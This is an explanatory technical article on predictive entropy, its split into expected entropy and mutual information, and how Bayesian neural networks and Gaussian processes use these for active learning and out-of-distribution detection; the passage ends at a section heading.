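# Predictive entropy as a measure of model uncertainty on generated inputs and a flag for out-of-distribution samples

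## What are a Bayesian neural network, a generated input and an out-of-distribution input?

Predictive entropy measures how uncertain a classifier's prediction is. It is low when nearly all the probability falls on one label and high when the probability is spread over several. Researchers usually compute it with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of values. They use it to judge how much to trust a prediction and to detect inputs unlike the training data. Both uses are harder when the input comes from a program, such as an image from a generative model, because the image may not show anything real.

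### From one network to an average over many

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one probability for each label on a fixed list. The last layer of a neural network computes a raw score for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Training adjusts the weights w, often millions of them, until the network gives high probability to the correct labels in the training data D.

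A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits labelled 0 to 9, still returns ten probabilities that sum to one when given a picture of a shoe. It has no eleventh output for "none of these". Training constrains the network's output only on digits, so nothing pushes the ten probabilities towards being roughly equal on other inputs. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a sketch of a two-class problem. At a point far from the training data, the fitted curve of raw scores reaches an extreme value, which the softmax turns into a probability of 1. Other curves would have fitted the training data about as well but given different scores at that point. A single fitted network represents only one of these curves, so its output doesn't measure how much the training data left undetermined.

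The Bayesian remedy is to keep the alternatives. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weight settings chosen before any data arrive, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. The result, p(w | D), is the posterior. It favours weight settings that fit the data and that the prior did not rule out. To classify a new input, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

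p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

The integral is the exact average, and the sum on the right approximates it using T weight settings, w₁ to w_T, sampled from the posterior. Predictive entropy is the entropy, or spread, of this averaged prediction.

Suppose T is 4 and the input is the shoe. Two of the sampled networks assign a probability of 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "2", and the other two assign 0.1 to "7" and 0.9 to "2". Each network's prediction looks confident, but the average probability is 0.5 for each label. For an ordinary handwritten 7, all four networks assign 0.9 to "7", so the average is also 0.9.

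### Four ways to obtain posterior samples

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network of useful size, because the denominator p(D) requires integrating over every possible setting of the weights. Practitioners use approximations instead, and four are common.

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to adopt because it needs no change to a network that already uses dropout. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network T times with different units missing, and average the results. They showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. However, the samples all come from one network with different units removed.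 Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the method tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data and that its results depend on the dropout rate.

A deep ensemble is a set of complete neural networks whose predicted probabilities are averaged. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the same training data. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the results were worse. They proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks, with no prior or posterior. Later researchers interpret the networks as draws from separate regions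 of the posterior, which would let them stand in for posterior samples. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to make each prediction.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q until it lies as close to the posterior as its shape allows. In a common version every weight gets its own Gaussian, with a mean and a variance to learn, which doubles the number of parameters. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which grows as two distributions come apart. The posterior is unknown, so one cannot evaluate that divergence directly, but minimising it is equivalent to minimising

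KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)]

The first term keeps q close to the prior, and the second favors weights that fit the data. After training, one samples weights from q as approximate posterior samples. Monte Carlo dropout is formally a special case with an unusual choice of q.

The Laplace approximation treats a trained network's weights as the peak of the posterior, measures how steeply the training loss rises around them, and fits a Gaussian that is wider in directions where the loss rises more slowly. *laplax* (2025), which introduces a software package for the method, describes it as an efficient way to make a standard network Bayesian after training. Practitioners often apply it only to the last layer to save computation. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this leaves out any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

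The choice among the four methods matters because averaging helps only where the sampled networks differ. If all T networks extrapolate to the shoe in the same way, their average is as confident as any one of them. Dropout, the usual variational methods and the Laplace approximation all sample networks near one good solution, whereas the networks in a deep ensemble are trained from separate starts and tend to reach different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg think this is the main reason deep ensembles have beaten the other approximations in most comparisons, although the lead shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right.

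### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model lacks knowledge. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a model trained to predict coin flips, which can do no better than assign a probability of one half to each side, however many flips it has learned from. Noisy sensors and annotators who disagree about a label also cause aleatoric uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, offer a test for it, which is whether the outcome would stay unpredictable even to someone who knew the true probabilities.

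Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data could reduce. The shoe is an example because no training image constrains what a digit classifier should do with it, so many weight settings that agree on digits can disagree on the shoe. Epistemic uncertainty can also arise for classes that are in the training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), gives the example of a training set with 100 dogs and one cat. The resulting classifier does badly on cats, and more cat pictures would fix this.

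A coin and a shoe can both produce an averaged prediction split evenly between two labels, so the average alone does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this distinction is a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either, depending on the chosen features and class of models. The outcome of a toss is pure chance for a model whose only input is that the coin was tossed. If the inputs also included the speed and angle of the throw, the model could learn to predict some of that variability.

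### Generated inputs

A generated input is one made by a program rather than recorded by a camera or another instrument. Five kinds matter for this subject.

- Decoded images come from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image into a short code and the second, the decoder, rebuilds an image from the code. A code that no real image produced yields a new image. Smith and Gal compressed MNIST digits to two numbers each, which let them lay out the decoded images as a map on a plane.
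- Interpolated images lie between two existing ones. Blending the pixels gives something like a double exposure. Blending the codes and decoding the result can give a single shape partway between the two.
- Sampled images come from a generative model, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture.
- Synthetic test cases come from software that builds or alters inputs in search of a classifier's mistakes.
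- Adversarial examples start from a real image and add a small change chosen to cause an error. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss). To a human eye the picture may look the same as before.

A photograph in a labelled dataset normally shows something that an annotator has identified. Generated inputs often come with no guarantee that they have one correct label. An image that blends a 1 and a 7 may fit both labels, and a decoder can produce a blurred image that isn't recognisable as any digit.

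### Out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the training distribution would produce. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the training set. A photograph of a shoe is OOD for a classifier trained on digits, but not for one trained on photographs of clothing that include shoes.

An input can be out-of-distribution because of what it shows or how it looks. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines the first case, semantic shift, as test images from classes that were absent from training. It defines the second, covariate shift, as a change in the distribution of images, p(x), while the relation of image to label, p(y | x), stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can have both. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle that appears before a system with no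 bicycle category, and its example of covariate shift is familiar categories seen at night.

Researchers disagree about whether a known class with a changed appearance should count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) takes the narrow view, common in work on detection, that only new classes count and that a classifier should handle known classes in unusual light or style. Valdenegro-Toro takes the broad view, in which a dog is OOD if its breed is missing from the training set. A score that rises on night photographs of cars is therefore a false alarm under the narrow view but a correct detection under the broad one.

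Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how hard they are to detect. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 photographs of other things are "near" and harder to detect, while MNIST digits are "far" and easier. *COOkeD* describes near sets as differing from the training data only in class, and far sets as also differing strongly in appearance.

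Generated inputs don't fit neatly into these categories. A generated input need not be OOD, since a good generator's picture of a 7 may be as typical as any in the training set. A smear produced by a decoder is clearly unlike the training data, but it doesn't belong to a new class because it isn't a picture of anything.

### Thresholds and AUROC

To turn an uncertainty score s(x) into a detector, one picks a threshold λ and flags every input with s(x) ≥ λ. Suppose a digit classifier gives scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to three real digits, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two pictures of shoes. A threshold of 0.4 flags both shoes but also the digit at 0.6, which may be badly written. A threshold of 0.7 does not flag that digit, but it misses the shoe at 0.5. No threshold separates the digits from the shoes, because one digit scores higher than one of the shoes.

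Comparisons between scores should not depend on one choice of λ, so researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of shoes correctly flagged against the share of digits wrongly flagged as λ varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen shoe scores higher than a randomly chosen digit. In the example, the shoe scores higher in five of the six shoe–digit pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, foreign inputs tend to look more certain than familiar ones.

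A network can make confident mistakes even when the AUROC is high. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and used the entropy of its predictions to detect images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The AUROC was 0.97, but some items of clothing received very low entropy, and some genuine digits, including malformed ones, received high entropy.

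### Two questions about a generated input

A classifier's uncertainty about a generated input concerns its prediction, and doesn't always indicate whether the input itself is badly made or unlike the training data. Smith and Gal searched the codes of their autoencoder and found a decoded image that was essentially nonsense, yet their dropout network classified it as a 2 with high confidence. Conversely, a cleanly drawn figure halfway between a 1 and a 7 ought to get a split prediction, since either label would be fair, even though there is nothing wrong with the drawing and the training set may well contain others like it.

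## How is predictive entropy computed, and what are its two parts?

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a prediction p that gives probabilities p₁, …, p_C to C labels, the formula, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The term −log p_c is the surprise of label c. It is zero for a label with probability 1 and grows as the label becomes less probable. Entropy is the average surprise, with each label weighted by its probability. A label with probability 0 adds nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit equals 0.693 nats.

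Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log C, when all C labels are equally likely. The maximum is 0.693 for two labels, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand. An entropy of 0.693 therefore means that a classifier of cats and dogs gives each label a probability of 1/2, but in a digit classifier it could mean an even split between 1 and 7, with nothing on the other eight digits. A threshold chosen for one task doesn't carry over to a task with a different number of labels.

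### From T predictions to one number

The calculation for an input x has five steps, and predictive entropy is ready after the third.

1. Run x through the network T times, each time with a different posterior sample of the weights, and keep the C probabilities from each pass.
2. For each label c, average its T probabilities to get p̄_c.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged prediction, H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c. This is the predictive entropy.
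4. Go back to the T separate predictions, compute the entropy of each, and average the results. This is the expected entropy.
5. Subtract the expected entropy from the predictive entropy. The difference is the mutual information.

Steps 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because they differ only in whether you average before or after computing the entropy. Smith and Gal point out that earlier researchers had used expected entropy, mutual information or the variance of the samples to detect adversarial examples, mostly without considering how the choice affected the results.

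Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging the raw scores before the softmax, instead of the probabilities, changes the resulting confidence. Suppose one network gives "7" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.40, with "1" as the only other label. Averaging the probabilities gives "7" a probability of 0.695 and an entropy of 0.615. Averaging the raw scores and then applying the softmax gives "7" a probability of 0.89 and an entropy of 0.346, because the confident network's scores are much further apart and have more influence on the average.

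Nearly all the computing time goes into the T passes, so T is usually small. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, used 5 ensemble members, 20 dropout passes and 30 samples from a slower sampling method to classify emotions in Reddit comments. With T = 1, as in their single-network baseline, averaging changes nothing, so predictive entropy equals expected entropy and mutual information is zero for every input.

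### Why the total splits in two

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one unknown quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two unknowns are the label y and the weights w. Before anyone knows which weights are right, the uncertainty about the label is H(p̄). Once the weights are known, it is the entropy of that one network's prediction, which on average is the expected entropy. The reduction is the mutual information:

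I(y; w | x, D) = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the prediction from posterior sample t. Moving the last term to the other side gives the identity

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

A second way to write the mutual information shows why it measures disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of one network's prediction from the average is

KL(pₜ ‖ p̄) = Σ_c pₜ,c log pₜ,c − Σ_c pₜ,c log p̄_c

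Averaging both sides over the T samples turns the first sum into minus the expected entropy. In the second sum, log p̄_c is the same for every sample and pₜ,c averages to p̄_c, so that sum, with its minus sign, becomes H(p̄). The average divergence is therefore H(p̄) minus the expected entropy, which is again the mutual information. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so mutual information is zero exactly when all T predictions agree. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) also lists this formula under the name Jensen–Shannon divergence.

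Because neither part can be negative, mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that it also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, C, or the number of samples, T, whichever is smaller. If an ensemble of five models classifies photographs into a thousand categories, mutual information can reach at most log 5, or 1.609, while predictive entropy can reach log 1000, or 6.908.

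Predictive entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information for any set of predictions. Treating expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty is a separate assumption. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) disputes it, arguing that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

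### Three inputs and four networks

Take a classifier with two labels, "1" and "7", and four posterior samples.

| Input | Predictions of the four networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all four give (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | two give (0.99, 0.01), two give (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| C | all four give (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

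The averaged prediction for both A and B is (0.5, 0.5), which has the highest predictive entropy possible with two labels. Input A could be the cleanly drawn figure halfway between a 1 and a 7, for which all four networks give even odds. Input B could be the shoe, for which two networks give nearly all the probability to the first label and two give it to the second. More training data of the right kind would resolve the disagreement about B but would not change the predictions for A.

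A filter that discards generated images with high predictive entropy would discard both images. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep only images with one clear label, but if the aim is to find images unlike the training data, discarding A is a mistake that filtering by mutual information would avoid.

Input C has low values in every column. It could be a tidy handwritten 1 or a nonsense image like the decoded smear that Smith and Gal's network confidently classified as a 2. If all four networks extrapolate in the same way, no formula applied to their predictions can distinguish the two. Mutual information must also be low, since it cannot exceed the predictive entropy of 0.056. Only different posterior samples, or information from outside the predictions, could reveal that the image is nonsense.

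### From active learning to a general decomposition

The split first became useful in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. One information-theoretic approach, which goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, is to pick the example whose label should teach the model most about its parameters. As a formula, one chooses the x that maximises

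H(w | D) − E_y[H(w | D, x, y)]

This is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over weights after seeing the label y. It is hard to compute directly because the entropy of a distribution over many parameters is usually intractable, and the second term requires a new posterior for every candidate example and every label it might receive. A pool of 10,000 images with ten possible labels would require 100,000 posterior updates.

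Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by noticing that this objective is a mutual information, which is symmetric: the label gives as much information about the weights as the weights give about the label. The objective therefore equals H(p̄) minus the expected entropy, which involves only distributions over labels and the current posterior. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks examples, such as input B, on which the model is uncertain overall but individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

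Houlsby and colleagues also explained when predictive entropy alone is enough. An older method, maximum entropy sampling, omits the second term, the expected entropy. This is harmless in a regression where the noise is equally strong everywhere, because the expected entropy is the same for every input and doesn't affect the ranking. In classification, the noise varies from input to input, and the older method can keep selecting inputs near the boundary between classes, where the label is close to random and provides little information.

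Their experiments used Gaussian processes. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) applied the formulas to image networks, using T dropout passes in place of the posterior. Its MNIST experiment started with 20 labelled digits and added ten at a time. Reaching 5% test error took 335 labelled images with mutual information, 355 with predictive entropy and 835 with random choice. The gap between the two entropy-based scores may be small because few MNIST digits are truly ambiguous, so subtracting the expected entropy changes little.

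*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) presents a general way to divide a Bayesian network's predictive entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The paper tests it on a curve whose noise varied along its length, using 750 points clustered in three places. Mutual information, the epistemic part, was high in the sparse stretches between the clusters, where new data would help, but predictive entropy did not pick out those stretches.

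They then let each score choose new training data for 150 rounds and measured the resulting model's average log-likelihood on a test set, where higher is better. On the noisy curve, mutual information reached −1.79 and predictive entropy −1.92. On a simulated control problem with abrupt random jumps, the figures were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third task, where both scores rose in the same region, the results were nearly equal at −2.04 and −2.06. All three were toy problems, but the results fit the formula, since subtracting the expected entropy changes the ranking only if that term differs between inputs.

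### Mutual information as a weighted variance

Another way to measure disagreement is to compute the variance of each label's probability across the T samples. The two measures are closely related. Expand the entropy of one network's prediction around the average p̄:

H(pₜ) ≈ H(p̄) + Σ_c (−1 − log p̄_c)(pₜ,c − p̄_c) − ½ Σ_c (pₜ,c − p̄_c)² / p̄_c

The factor 1/p̄_c appears because the second derivative of −p log p is −1/p. Averaging over the samples removes the middle term, since deviations from an average sum to zero. It also turns the squared deviations into variances. The left-hand side becomes the expected entropy, and rearranging gives

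mutual information ≈ ½ Σ_c Var[p_c] / p̄_c

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive this formula and use its separate terms to show which labels the networks disagree about. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives the same form differently, as the leading term of mutual information when the training set is large. The epistemic part is reducible in the sense that this term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so doubling the data roughly halves it.

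Smith and Gal had made a similar argument to explain why researchers who used plain softmax variance got reasonable results. They expanded the logarithm instead of the entropy, replacing log p with p − 1. The mutual information then becomes approximately Σ_c Var[p_c], with no division by the mean. This sum is C times the average variance across labels. But p − 1 is close to log p only when p is near 1, so their approximation is poor for improbable labels. Three two-label cases show how the formulas compare, with variance computed as the mean squared deviation.

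| Predictions, half the samples each | Exact mutual information | ½ Σ Var / mean | Σ Var |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.0201 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.637 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| (1.00, 0.00) and (0.98, 0.02) | 0.0070 | 0.0051 | 0.0002 |

When the networks disagree mildly around an even split, both approximations are almost exact. When they disagree strongly, as on input B, both are about a quarter too low. In the third case, half the networks give a label zero probability and the other half give it a small one. The plain variance is then about 35 times too small, while the weighted version keeps most of the value. Toure and Stephens attribute this to the upper limit of μ(1 − μ) on the variance of a probability with mean μ, which makes the variance of a rare label tiny however much the networks disagree about it.

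They propose a check on the weighted formula based on skewness, the lopsidedness of the samples around their mean, and distrust the result when the check exceeds 0.3. The check can miss errors when the samples are symmetric about the mean, as in the second and third cases, where the skewness is zero but the formula's result is a quarter or more too low. Once the T predictions are available, calculating the exact mutual information takes almost no extra computation, so the approximation is more useful for explaining why variance works than for replacing the entropy calculation.

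### Too few samples make the model look certain

Predictive entropy computed from a handful of posterior samples is too low on average. The reason is that entropy is concave, meaning that a blend of two predictions has at least as much entropy as the two have on average. Jensen's inequality extends this to any random prediction p̂:

E[H(p̂)] ≤ H(E[p̂])

The average of T samples, p̄_T, is random because another T samples would give a slightly different average. Its expected value is the exact posterior average p̄_∞, so E[H(p̄_T)] ≤ H(p̄_∞).

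Input B shows how much a small sample can underestimate predictive entropy. If half of the posterior gives (0.99, 0.01) and half gives (0.01, 0.99), the true predictive entropy is 0.693. The four networks in the table happened to split evenly, but independent draws often don't. A single sample always gives 0.056, and the expected estimate is 0.375 with two samples, 0.584 with five and 0.669 with twenty.

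Christensen and colleagues show that the shortfall is exactly the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of p̄_T from p̄_∞. Expected entropy has no such bias because it is a plain average, so the whole error is in the mutual information estimate. An average of T independent samples has 1/T of the variance of one sample, so by the variance formula the shortfall is roughly the mutual information divided by T. An ensemble of five therefore underestimates mutual information by about a fifth, and twenty dropout passes underestimate it by about a twentieth.

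The error is largest where the networks disagree most, and detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on that disagreement. Because the error also depends on T, scores computed with different T are not comparable. An engineer who sets a threshold using twenty passes and then switches to five to save time will flag fewer inputs, even though the model has not changed.

Christensen and colleagues reduce the bias with the jackknife, a statistical method that recomputes an estimate with each sample left out in turn. If H₋ᵢ is the entropy of the average without sample i, the corrected predictive entropy is

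T · H(p̄_T) − ((T − 1)/T) Σᵢ H₋ᵢ

This correction needs no extra passes through the network. For ensembles trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, it kept the average mutual information mostly constant as the number of samples changed. It is approximate when samples are few, and the error can be large, as with input B. Leaving out any one of the four networks gives an entropy of 0.639, so the corrected value is 4 × 0.693 − 3 × 0.639, or about 0.856, which is above the two-label maximum of 0.693. The correction is therefore better suited to comparing averages over many inputs than to scoring a single image.

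### Continuous outputs

Some networks predict a number, such as a height or a pixel's brightness, instead of a label. The corresponding quantity is differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density f:

H = −∫ f(y) log f(y) dy

For a Gaussian with variance σ², the surprise −log f(y) is ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The second term averages to ½, so the entropy is

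H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

The differential entropy of a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ is ½ log(2πe) + log σ, or about 1.419 + log σ. It rises with the spread, but unlike the entropy of a discrete distribution, it can be negative and depends on the units. It is negative when σ is below about 0.242, so zero doesn't mean certainty. A predicted height with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres has an entropy of 3.72 in centimetres and −0.88 in metres. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) therefore calls differential entropy a relative measure, not an absolute one. *Measurement uncertainty relations for position and momentum* (2017), a paper on quantum physics, applies it only after dividing out the units.

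Mutual information does not depend on the units of the output. Changing from metres to centimetres adds log 100 to both entropies, and subtracting the expected entropy from the predictive entropy cancels this constant.

There is also a practical difficulty. When each posterior sample predicts its own Gaussian, their average is a mixture that may have several peaks, and its entropy has no simple formula. Depeweg and colleagues estimated it from the distances between sampled outputs and cautioned that such estimates are difficult in high dimensions. Many researchers use variance instead, which divides exactly:

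total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

If two networks predict heights of 170 and 180 centimetres, each with a variance of 25, the aleatoric part is 25, the epistemic part is also 25, and the total is 50. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that this variance split and the entropy split are two cases of one general law and differ in how they measure distance from the average. The choice between variance and entropy can still affect which prediction counts as more uncertain. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) notes that when distributions have several peaks, one can have a smaller variance but a larger entropy than another.

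### Maximum probability and variation ratio

For classifiers, the simplest alternative to entropy is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability in the prediction. A low value indicates uncertainty. It needs only one network and one pass, but can also be taken from the averaged prediction. Gal and colleagues define the variation ratio as 1 − max_c p̄_c, which reverses the averaged score so that a higher value means less certainty.

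With two labels, entropy and the variation ratio always rank inputs identically, because the larger probability determines the smaller one. With more labels, the rankings can differ. The prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) has a variation ratio of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.693. The prediction (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a lower variation ratio, 0.4, but a higher entropy, 1.228, because entropy also depends on how widely the remaining probability is spread. A threshold on entropy could therefore flag only the second prediction, even though the variation ratio ranks it as the less uncertain of the two.

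In Gal and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the variation ratio did slightly better than entropy, reaching 5% error with 295 labelled images, while entropy needed 355. But both scores depend only on the averaged prediction, so neither can distinguish input A from input B.

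## Why should uncertainty rise far from the training data, and when does it not?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by predictive entropy relies on the assumption that posterior samples agree on inputs from the training distribution and disagree on inputs from outside it (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*).

Posterior samples agree on the training data because each one has to fit the training labels fairly well. Whether they disagree about an unfamiliar input, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier, depends on which functions the prior favours.

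Expected entropy, the other part of predictive entropy, doesn't reliably show that an input is out of distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the process that produced the data, and D'Angelo and Henning point out that it exists only for inputs that process can produce. There is no true probability that a shoe is a 7, so a digit classifier's expected entropy on a shoe doesn't estimate anything and may be high or low by accident. They therefore measure only disagreement, as the standard deviation of the model's output across posterior samples.

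### A model that satisfies the assumption

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

where l is a length scale. Function values at inputs much closer than l are almost equal, and values at inputs much further apart are almost independent. An observation therefore gives a lot of information about nearby inputs and almost none about distant ones.

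Before any data arrive, the variance is k(x, x) = 1 everywhere. After n training examples, the variance at a new input x* is

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ)

where the βᵢ depend on the training inputs and the noise. With a single training input x₁ and noise variance s², this becomes 1 − k(x*, x₁)² / (1 + s²). If l is 1 and s² is 0.02, the variance is 0.02 at the training input, 0.64 one unit away and 0.98 two units away.

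The sum in the formula resembles kernel density estimation, which estimates a probability density by placing a bump on each example and adding up the bumps. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the variance as roughly a constant minus p(x), the density of the training inputs. Predictive entropy works as well as disagreement here because the prediction is Gaussian with variance σ² + s², and s² is the same everywhere, so the prediction's entropy ranks inputs exactly as σ² does.

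The argument holds only if the kernel shrinks with distance and the prior variance is the same everywhere. It also applies only to regression with Gaussian noise, because the posterior in classification has no closed form.

### Two hypotheses that never agree

Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee that uncertainty rises far from the training data. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, give a counterexample with only two hypotheses, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g, with inputs in a bounded range.

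Suppose a model considers only two functions, g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with equal prior probability. Without noise, observing y = 0 at x = 0 rules out h. Every posterior sample is then g, so the samples agree at x = 1,000 as well as at x = 0.1. With noise, the posterior takes more observations to concentrate on g. If g is the true function and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each observation adds 0.5 on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of g. After 20 observations the odds are typically around e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1, even if every x was between 0 and 1.

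The inference here is exact, and the true function is one of the hypotheses. The model is certain at x = 1,000 because the prior contains no function that matches g on the training range but differs from it elsewhere. If the prior did contain such a function, no amount of data from that range could distinguish it from g, and the model would remain uncertain at x = 1,000.

A large neural network can represent many functions that fit the digits but differ on the shoe. D'Angelo and Henning question whether this is enough to raise uncertainty on the shoe. Such functions create disagreement only if they have substantial posterior probability, and since they fit the data equally well, their relative probabilities come from the prior.

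### How architecture and weight prior shape the uncertainty

A network with weights drawn from the prior p(w) is a random function, so the architecture and p(w) together define a prior over functions, although nobody chose that prior directly. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows, provided the variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the width. D'Angelo and Henning used this correspondence to compute exact posteriors, so that approximation errors could not explain their results.

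Most networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), as their activation function. For one wide hidden layer, d input dimensions, and weight and bias variances of 1, the kernel gives a prior variance of

k(x, x) = 1 + ½(1 + ‖x‖² / d)

With two input dimensions, this is 1.5 at the origin and 26.5 at a distance of 10. The comparison with density estimation fails for two reasons. The uncertainty before training depends on the distance from the origin, which for MNIST is an all-black image. D'Angelo and Henning also found that the kernel's value for a pair of inputs did not track the distance between them.

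In one experiment, several models were trained on 20 points from two clusters in a plane. With the RBF kernel, disagreement was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide ReLU network also solved the task, but its disagreement did not follow the clusters. Finite ReLU networks gave similar results when sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate method. A harder dataset had 50 points on two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or in the gap between the rings. Only the RBF kernel and a network built from RBF units were uncertain in both empty regions.

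The weight prior also affects uncertainty away from the training data. In a one-dimensional regression, two versions of the same network used different priors, one with the variance scaled by the network's width and one without. Both versions fitted the data, but their uncertainties away from it were very different.

The RBF kernel lost its advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images per pair to separate pairs of MNIST digits. They then tested whether disagreement could detect the other eight digits or clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

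| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, l = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, l = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The RBF kernel compares images pixel by pixel, and by that measure some pictures of clothing are closer to a training digit than some test digits are. A short length scale therefore leaves some test digits with high uncertainty, and a long one gives some clothing low uncertainty.

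The ReLU kernel's 0.995 is hard to interpret. When D'Angelo and Henning examined flat slices through the space of images, the points where this model was least uncertain barely looked like digits. A test on clothing can't reveal such regions because no clothing lies in them. D'Angelo and Henning suggest also generating inputs from regions of low uncertainty and checking whether these inputs resemble the training data.

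They also describe a conflict between detection and accuracy, using a sine wave observed at 35 points. A periodic kernel, which assumes that the pattern repeats, had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. It also had a better marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for choosing between Bayesian models. But it remained confident far outside the observed range. That confidence is justified if the wave continues, yet it makes the model useless for detecting inputs from outside the range, so choosing the kernel by marginal likelihood would give the worse detector.

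### Comparing disagreement with a known density

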